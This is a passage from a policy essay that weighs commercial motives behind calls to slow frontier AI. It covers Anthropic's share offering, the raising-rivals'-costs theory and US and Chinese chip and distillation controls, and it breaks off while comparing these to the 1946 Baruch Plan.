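But Altman may have had commercial reasons to wait. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion below plan, and reports that the company's president expects a listing in 2027. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so the shortfall is uncertain. OpenAI could also raise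 money privately while it waited. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*.

Karpf complains that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman looks more sincere than Amodei by that test, yet Karpf trusts Altman less. The test is also poor because someone who believed that a careful company must stay at the frontier would want the money from going public too.

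### Raising rivals' costs

Amodei's rules could be meant to hurt Anthropic's rivals even though they would cost Anthropic money too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs competitors more, they will charge more or sell less, and the market price will go up. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit, provided it doesn't lose too many sales.

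Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each and they cost $6 each to make, so it earns $400. A new rule raises its cost per unit by $1 and its rivals' by $3. If the market price rises to $12, the company earns $5 a unit and makes more than before as long as it sells more than 80 units. If the price rises by only 50 cents, it earns $3.50 a unit and makes less than before unless it takes at least 15 units of sales from its rivals.

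Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, auditors and test procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, close to Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, that is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue. For a company with revenue of $200 million, it is 25 per cent, which could easily put it out of business.

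Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 53, which Amodei wants to strengthen, both use a revenue threshold. The California law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under a threshold like that, the company with $200 million would avoid the $50 million cost and the one with $65 billion would pay it in full, which would slightly favour the smaller company.

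Such a threshold would have protected Anthropic as it grew. If the California law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have escaped the heaviest duties in a year when its revenue grew almost twelvefold, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion, according to Business Today. It would have had to comply in 2026, but $50 million is about 0.3 per cent of the $16.29 billion it took in during the first half of that year.

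The burden is worst for a company that has just crossed the threshold and is growing slowly. Compliance would take 10 per cent of revenue at $500 million, so some companies might try to stay below the threshold. A revenue threshold would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. If Congress defined the frontier by capability alone, the law would cover that company, but it would also bring back the problem the critics complain about.

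### Competition from cheaper models

American safety rules can raise prices only if customers have no alternative, and at present they can switch to Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay much more for the best model, and Anthropic depends on that. More than 80 per cent of its revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old.

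Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. If Anthropic slowed down while Moonshot carried on, Anthropic's customers could soon get something nearly as good for much less. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of its sales.

The commercial explanation is therefore more convincing for Amodei's measures against China than for his safety rules. The rules alone would leave Anthropic with higher costs and no way to raise its prices, but chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back the companies that are undercutting it. Combining a slowdown with these measures doesn't show which motive was behind the essay, because Anthropic would have good reason to do so whether it cared only about profit or only about keeping dangerous AI away from the Chinese Communist Party.

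The leading American companies might also gain from slowing down together. Each now has to keep training expensive new models because its old ones soon stop selling. If they all released models less often, each could earn money from a model for longer. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei asked for antitrust waivers to permit such coordination, but that Altman did not think OpenAI had to wait for one before starting work on shared standards.

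According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. A critic could read this as an admission that it wants to burden its rivals. But any company whose precautions slowed its progress would want its competitors to take them too, whether it was worried about safety or its market share.

Another part of the prospectus is more awkward for Amodei, who wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei can reply that a company that would lose by holding back alone has good reason to ask for a law. But Anthropic has now sold shares to people who expect it to achieve recursive self-improvement, and they will not welcome a long delay.

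Those shareholders will have limited power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose against its investors' financial interests. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for safety, but nobody can easily make them do so.

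### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how people with very different motives can support the same rule. His example was laws in parts of the United States that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, benefit because their legal competitors are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers don't have to argue for it.

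Critics usually bring up Yandle's theory to discredit a regulation, but the Baptists may be right about drinking even if the bootleggers profit. The campaign to slow AI has its Baptists, such as David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, who told The Indian Express that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. That would stop Anthropic's main business, so it is hard to explain as a favour to the company. Amodei could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, since he says he fears the technology and he would profit from some of the remedies he proposes.

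Commercial supporters often have more influence on the form of a rule than on whether politicians pass one. In a well-known case, American clean-air rules of the late 1970s required new coal-fired power stations to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This pleased producers of high-sulphur coal, because power stations had less reason to buy low-sulphur coal.

Karpf makes this sort of argument about embedded evaluators, asking who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators earning a fifth of what the employees around them earn would eventually apply to join them. If they earned as much, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001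 after hiding its debts. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires their presence and can impose fines.

This was a good objection to Amodei's first essay, in which the evaluators depended on the companies' own commitments. Part 2 answers much of it by making them compulsory and giving the authorities power to stop a training run. The question of pay remains, as does Karpf's larger worry that the industry is shaping its own regulation. Karpf also wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was already harsh in September, when Amodei asked for government help, and it does not describe Part 2.

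### Huang and Amodei

Opponents of a slowdown also have commercial interests, and those of Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, are the largest. Nvidia sells the chips on which most companies train their models, and export controls stop it from selling its best ones to China. In December 2025 Huang told reporters in Washington that Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can", according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). He supported export controls in principle but said the existing ones had not slowed China down. Republican senator John Kennedy skipped his colleagues' meeting with Huang because he did not consider Huang an objective source.

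Huang and Amodei were already arguing in public by then. In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying that.

In December 2026 Huang defended open models in a written statement to Congress, saying that the freedom to build with AI should belong to all Americans and not just "a handful of companies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. This is a respectable argument, and Satya Nadella, who supports pacing, also thinks that a few companies should not control AI. But in Yandle's terms, Huang has a commercial interest in open models as well as a moral case for them, because Nvidia publishes its own and now owns Hugging Face, which distributes other people's.

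A slowdown would not necessarily hurt Nvidia. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies may use for capabilities research, but in Part 2 he preferred to block models that are too capable for their safeguards. Parekh points out that only the first method would directly reduce demand for chips. Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic alongside the share offering, so Huang stands to profit from the company even though he has spent much of two years opposing its chief executive.

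Other executives' positions are just as hard to separate from their business. Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown. If every American company slowed down equally, Meta would stay behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Beijing has much the same objection. Musk supported Amodei, although his own AI company is also behind. That company belongs to SpaceX, which has agreed to sell Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity, according to CNA.

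A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, since nearly everyone in this argument has one, including people who contradict each other. Alberto makes the same point in Amodei's defence, saying that having to satisfy investors doesn't prevent Amodei from caring about other things. He adds that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had any power to bring it about. That record helps Amodei's case, although a young AI company also needs investors to believe that its technology is powerful.

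A company's interest in the outcome is still a good reason to check what it says, as the dispute over chip smuggling shows. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had carried chips into China in a fake pregnancy bump and packed with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as tall tales. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China (WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*). He said he had found no proof against Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. He also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

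Anthropic was right that smuggling was a real problem, although it had a commercial interest in saying so. If Chinese companies were getting the chips anyway, their progress is poor evidence of what export controls would do if the United States enforced them. Huang could still be right that the controls don't slow China down.

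## Whether security claims have served as cover for trade protection

US policy has already included the chip controls and crackdown on distillation that Amodei wants, and Chinese officials describe these measures as trade protection. In May 2025 China's Commerce Ministry called American guidance against Huawei's AI chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism", in Bishop's translation. In September 2026 it accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", WYSO reports. China has also cited security as a reason to keep out American chips and withhold minerals.

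Trade protection means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition. Security is a convenient excuse for it, because much of the evidence is secret and few politicians want to argue the other side. Four checks help to tell an excuse from a reason:

1. Is the measure limited to the stated danger?
2. Does the government apply it consistently?
3. Does the government trade it away for money or concessions?
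4. Do domestic firms gain from it?

A gain for domestic firms is weak evidence that a security claim is cover for protectionism, since almost any restriction helps somebody at home. Dropping a safeguard for a fee is stronger evidence, because the government either thinks the danger is smaller than it said or wants the money more than the safeguard. Dropping it in return for a rival's weapons or minerals is less suspicious, because states often exchange one kind of security for another. A measure can also fail the checks without being protectionist, for example if officials wanted to dominate a technology and didn't care which companies profited.

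### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that companies would need a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers or equipment for making advanced chips. It would refuse most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mainly military reasons. Officials wrote that China was using such chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions. They also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

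The rule also covers civilian buyers. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, which makes it hard to know where a chip will end up. This is a good argument, because the same chip can train a translation model or simulate a warhead, and American inspectors can't track it after it is sold.

But some officials wanted to do more than keep chips out of weapons laboratories. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) includes both aims, quoting one official on keeping technology from China's military and intelligence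 services and another on "U.S. technological leadership".

The Biden administration was consistent in its export controls. In October 2023 it extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also made approval easier for some products that faced foreign competition. That helped American sellers, but it was also sensible, since refusing a sale does not hurt a buyer who can get the same thing elsewhere. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

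These controls are an odd kind of protection, because they cost a leading American company sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Nvidia's Chinese sales still more than doubled in dollars over those years, so it lost sales it might have made. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei had the most to gain, because they no longer had to compete with Nvidia's best products at home. American AI developers also gained, because their Chinese rivals had to use worse chips. But BIS issued the rule almost two months before ChatGPT appeared, when these developers had little business to protect.

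### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and imposed the first export controls on model weights, a model's trained parameters. BIS sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, China could buy almost nothing, and most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India, faced limits on quantity.

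BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but it is hard to see why that required limiting chip exports to Switzerland. American cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build data centres abroad, provided they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States. So the rule favoured American cloud companies over foreign ones and hurt Nvidia, which attacked it.

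The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Its officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In giving these reasons, they did not dispute the danger that chips would leak to China, and they promised to keep the technology from adversaries in another way.

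They then took eighteen months to issue a replacement. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented time on chips they could not lawfully buy, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The delay was inconsistent for a government that considered Chinese access to these chips dangerous. But it isn't evidence that the security claim was a pretext, because the people who dropped the rule were not the people who wrote it.

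### Chips for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it reversed that decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the H20 was part of a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

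Within four months, Washington had called the H20 chip a security risk, traded it for minerals and claimed 15 per cent of its sales. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October, according to Asianet Newsable, so the government's share would have been only about $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, this time in return for a 25 per cent cut (JD Supra 2026). On BIS's scale, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 and more than three times the level at which controls have applied since 2022. BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026.

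The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government takes its share as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the new rule an independent laboratory in the United States has to test them before they go to China. The government charges the tariff when the chips enter the country for testing. The testing has a security purpose, since it confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but without it they would not enter the United States and the government could not charge the tariff.

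Some of the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) address the old military danger. Sellers must certify that the chips are not for military use, and buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Other conditions protect American customers. Exports may not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for the American market. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, so China can get at most a third of the chips shipped to the two countries.

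BIS says it limits supply to keep China's computing power from overtaking America's. Its general reason, the need to maintain "technological superiority", differs from the one it gave in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controls should change with technology and that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

If the danger is that China catches up, selling it chips two generations old may be safe, because the United States still has better ones. But the dangers cited in 2022 did not depend on who was ahead. A chip that could help design a warhead in 2022 can still do so in 2026, even if Nvidia now makes better ones. The administration could reply that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. That is a serious argument for selling, but it does not justify charging 25 per cent, which makes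 Huawei's chips more attractive.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington's 25% share of those sales would have been at most about $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China and gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

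### Chinese models and the distillation advisory

In early 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and states including Texas and New York barred its app from government devices. Their reason was that the app sends users' data to China. The bans matched that danger quite well, because they applied only to government users. The same reason would not justify a ban on downloading DeepSeek's open-weight models, since a company that runs one on its own computers sends no data to China.

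The models also have a real security weakness. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI-testing body, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. But the testers also compared price and performance, which have nothing to do with safety, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates".

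On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies hid behind resellers and pools of shared accounts, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

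The agencies gave both security and commercial reasons. They said better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave a commercial reason when he urged companies to stop campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies" (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)).

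Parts of the accusation are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after the original R1 came out, so the agencies must mean later versions or have the dates wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone build on them. Their description of the accounts and resellers is still detailed enough to take seriously, but the advisory doesn't make clear how much of the distillation broke any rule.

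The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded that many AI companies use distillation. The three security agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and the evasion, which break the American companies' terms of use. Companies and courts normally handle breaches of contract. Here the security agencies took up the matter on the companies' behalf, and the companies plainly benefit.

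The advisory barely restricts trade, though. The agencies only recommended steps, such as watching for accounts that run day and night and quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers. In mid-September the administration was still holding off on sanctioning the companies, and NDTV quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Washington had to "tread carefully" because Beijing could cut off rare earths. Fear of retaliation is enough to explain that restraint, even if officials believed their own warning.

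### Renting chips abroad

The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if they know the centre will rent Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million on BIS's performance scale, or about 750 H200s. Data centres that already rent Chinese companies more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

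The rule follows the stated danger more closely than the diffusion rule did. BIS dropped the worldwide tiers and the control on model weights, and it left out computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shops and video apps show their users. It also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they report monthly. The exemption gives them an advantage over local competitors, although Washington can also police them more easily.

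The rule does badly on consistency. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Several Chinese internet companies had also bought about 10,000 H200s each with Washington's approval, and each purchase provided about thirteen times as much computing power as the new limit for renting without a licence.

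But Washington did not trade this rule away, at least not at once. It announced the rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, when holding it back would have been an easy concession. The rule may also be expensive for Nvidia. The investment bank Jefferies expected it to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it had enough other customers to make up for the loss.

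### China's measures under the same checks

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the H20 back into China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden functions that could let someone track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that there were any, and the regulator published no evidence of one. But the regulator had some reason to ask, because members of the US Congress had proposed a law that would require exported chips to report their location.

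China's later conduct does not suggest that it feared backdoors. By November 2025 Beijing had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). In 2026 it let several of them receive about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restriction to a wish to depend less on American technology. A government that suspected sabotage might keep the chips out of ministries and power stations, but it would have little reason to ration them among video apps.

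Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon gain directly, because each Nvidia chip that stays in Hong Kong leaves a customer for them. Keeping them there is much closer to textbook trade protection than anything Washington has done with chips. It also has a security motive unrelated to backdoors. Washington has cut off China's supply several times, so China would be foolish not to make its own chips.

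China's controls on minerals are a different case. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October 2025 it extended the system to foreign companies, which would need Chinese permission to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). China would refuse permission for buyers with military connections.

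China cited national security for the October controls, which is plausible for some of them, since rare earths go into guided missiles and radar. Controls on anything with a trace of Chinese material go far beyond military uses. China announced the October controls ten days after the United States announced its "Affiliates Rule", which extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed companies. In November 2025 the two governments suspended both measures for a year. Bessent announced the US suspension as part of trade negotiations, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

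The Affiliates Rule had a plain security purpose, because without it a blacklisted company can buy what it wants through a subsidiary. Washington suspended the rule for a year to get minerals that its own weapons makers need. Beijing gave up controls that it had introduced a month earlier, probably so that it could trade them away. Both governments used their controls more for bargaining than for protecting an industry.

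China has since extended its side of the deal two months at a time. The October controls are suspended until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)) and the ban on gallium and similar minerals until 27 January. But licensing and the prohibition on exports to American military users remain, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington has never agreed to let Nvidia sell its newest chips to China. Both governments have bargained with their broad controls but kept those most closely tied to their stated security concerns.

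### China as an argument against regulation at home

The rivalry with China is also useful to people who want fewer rules for American companies. On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. It asked for relief from state AI laws, counting 781 bills that state legislators had proposed that year, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei and suggested that allied countries ban Chinese-made models that endanger privacy or security. It also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted works. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

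The argument about copyright is weaker than it sounds. Even if American companies need books and newspapers to keep up with China, Congress could let them use the material and make them pay for it. The race is therefore a reason to grant access but little reason to make it free. OpenAI had valued its business in the hundreds of billions of dollars that year, so authors' fees were unlikely to decide who won.

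In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with adversaries for supremacy.

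Fifty sets of rules would burden a small company, and a developer that had to alter its models for each state might well lose time. But much state legislation concerns matters such as faked sexual images and software that screens job applicants, and it is hard to explain how China gains when a state bans such images or inspects such software. In his order, Trump asked Congress to leave child safety laws in place, thereby conceding that some rules do no harm in the race.

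Trump also signed the order three days after announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. That timing is awkward for the argument that state AI laws help China, since better chips surely help it more. Chinese companies have had to pass security assessments and register many of their generative AI services since 2023, and they have narrowed the gap anyway. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, but their example makes it hard to claim that regulation and progress are incompatible.

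Amodei, who supports the chip controls, opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. He and OpenAI could both cite the rivalry with China because it doesn't imply any particular domestic policy. Anyone who cites the rivalry as a reason to oppose a law has to show how that law would slow frontier development and by how much. OpenAI's submission, Bessent's remarks about data centres and Sacks's remarks about queues for testing mostly don't show this.

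### The security exception in trade law

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) offer a possible test of whether a security claim is genuine. Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members to restrict exports by licence or quota. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or goods for supplying a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

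For decades the United States has argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole decision to the government concerned. A WTO panel rejected that view on 5 April 2019 in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, although Russia won the case. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided that it could judge whether an emergency existed, and found that one had existed since 2014. It left Russia to define its essential interests and decide what was necessary, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures were not implausible as protection for those interests.

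On 12 December 2022 China opened a WTO case against the chip controls, arguing that they restricted trade to preserve American dominance. Washington replied that the WTO is not the right forum for discussing national security. No panel has ruled on the complaint.

If a WTO panel reviewed the US export controls of October 2022, they would have a fair chance of being upheld. The security exception covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", and the argument about military-civil fusion fits that wording closely. The exception does not obviously cover concerns about the surveillance of citizens. The H200 policy would be harder to defend, because a panel looking for good faith would have to ask why the United States allowed sales that affected an essential security interest in return for a 25 per cent cut. But the standard in the Russian case is so easy to meet that even a measure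 with largely protectionist aims could satisfy it.

A ruling against the United States would probably have no practical effect. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a response to an international emergency. The United States appealed. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments, so the appeal keeps the rulings from taking effect.

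China has its own reasons to avoid a strict test of national security claims. In 2014 it lost a WTO case over limits on rare-earth exports, which it had defended as conservation, and it then dropped its quotas. In 2025 it cited national security to justify new controls, so a precedent that let outsiders examine such claims closely would open those controls to scrutiny too.

### The measures compared

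| Measure | Limited to the stated danger | Consistent | Traded away | Domestic firms gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Mostly | Yes, under Biden | Not by Biden | AI developers gain, Nvidia loses |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | No | No, dropped within four months | No clear trade | Cloud companies gain, Nvidia loses |
| US sales of H20 and H200 chips | Partly | No | Yes, for minerals and money | Nvidia gains |
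| US bans on DeepSeek on government devices | Yes | Largely | No | Slightly |
| US distillation advisory, September 2026 | Partly | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| US limits on renting chips, November 2026 | Mostly | No | Not so far | Cloud companies gain, Nvidia may lose |
| Override of US state AI laws | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese limits on Nvidia chips | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | No | No, suspended within a month | Yes | Unclear |
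| Chinese ban on minerals for the US military | Yes | Yes | No | Little |

Protectionism is the best description of China's limits on Nvidia chips but a poor description of the American controls of 2022. A different president allowed the H20 and H200 sales, so they do not show that those controls were a pretext from the start, but they do show that a government can sell exemptions from a security measure once it is in place.

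This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which needs the chip controls to hold for three to five years. In 2025 Washington gave up part of them in exchange for magnets and a share of the revenue. It opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of those chips out. If a company slowed down because it trusted the controls to preserve its lead, that lead would depend on the outcome of the next trade negotiation.

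## How earlier warnings and calls for restraint were read: atomic energy, missiles and CFCs

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. In the late 1950s American officials, politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, backed limits on them. Each time, sceptics suspected the speakers of seeking an advantage, as Beijing and Washington now suspect Amodei. Enough evidence has since emerged to judge how far the sceptics were right.

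### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch gave the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. He argued that this would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant not run by the authority would be a violation.

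The order of steps favoured the United States:

1. Governments would agree on a charter for the authority, including punishments for violators and the stages by which control would take effect.
2. The authority would start work. One of its earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium.
3. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

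Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans still had their bombs, and Washington could then have walked away. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". They describe the opening step as a survey of Soviet resources, which is harsher than what Baruch proposed. He wanted to survey the whole world and left the exact stages to the charter. But the burden would still have been heavier for Moscow, because secrecy about its ore and research was most of what it had to bargain with.

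Baruch also wanted to suspend the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could block any punishment of itself. Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. The American report he based his plan on had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe think the clause probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. But it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse the plan.

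Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. His plan, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, was for countries to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

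Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN in October 1946 that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Observers could suspect this from public facts alone. The United States was still making bombs and had begun testing them at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, warned him in July that such actions made Washington look as if it were only "paying lip service to peace". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. Wallace also complained that Moscow had only its uranium and its research to bargain with, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Truman asked him to resign that September.

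### Did Washington mean it?

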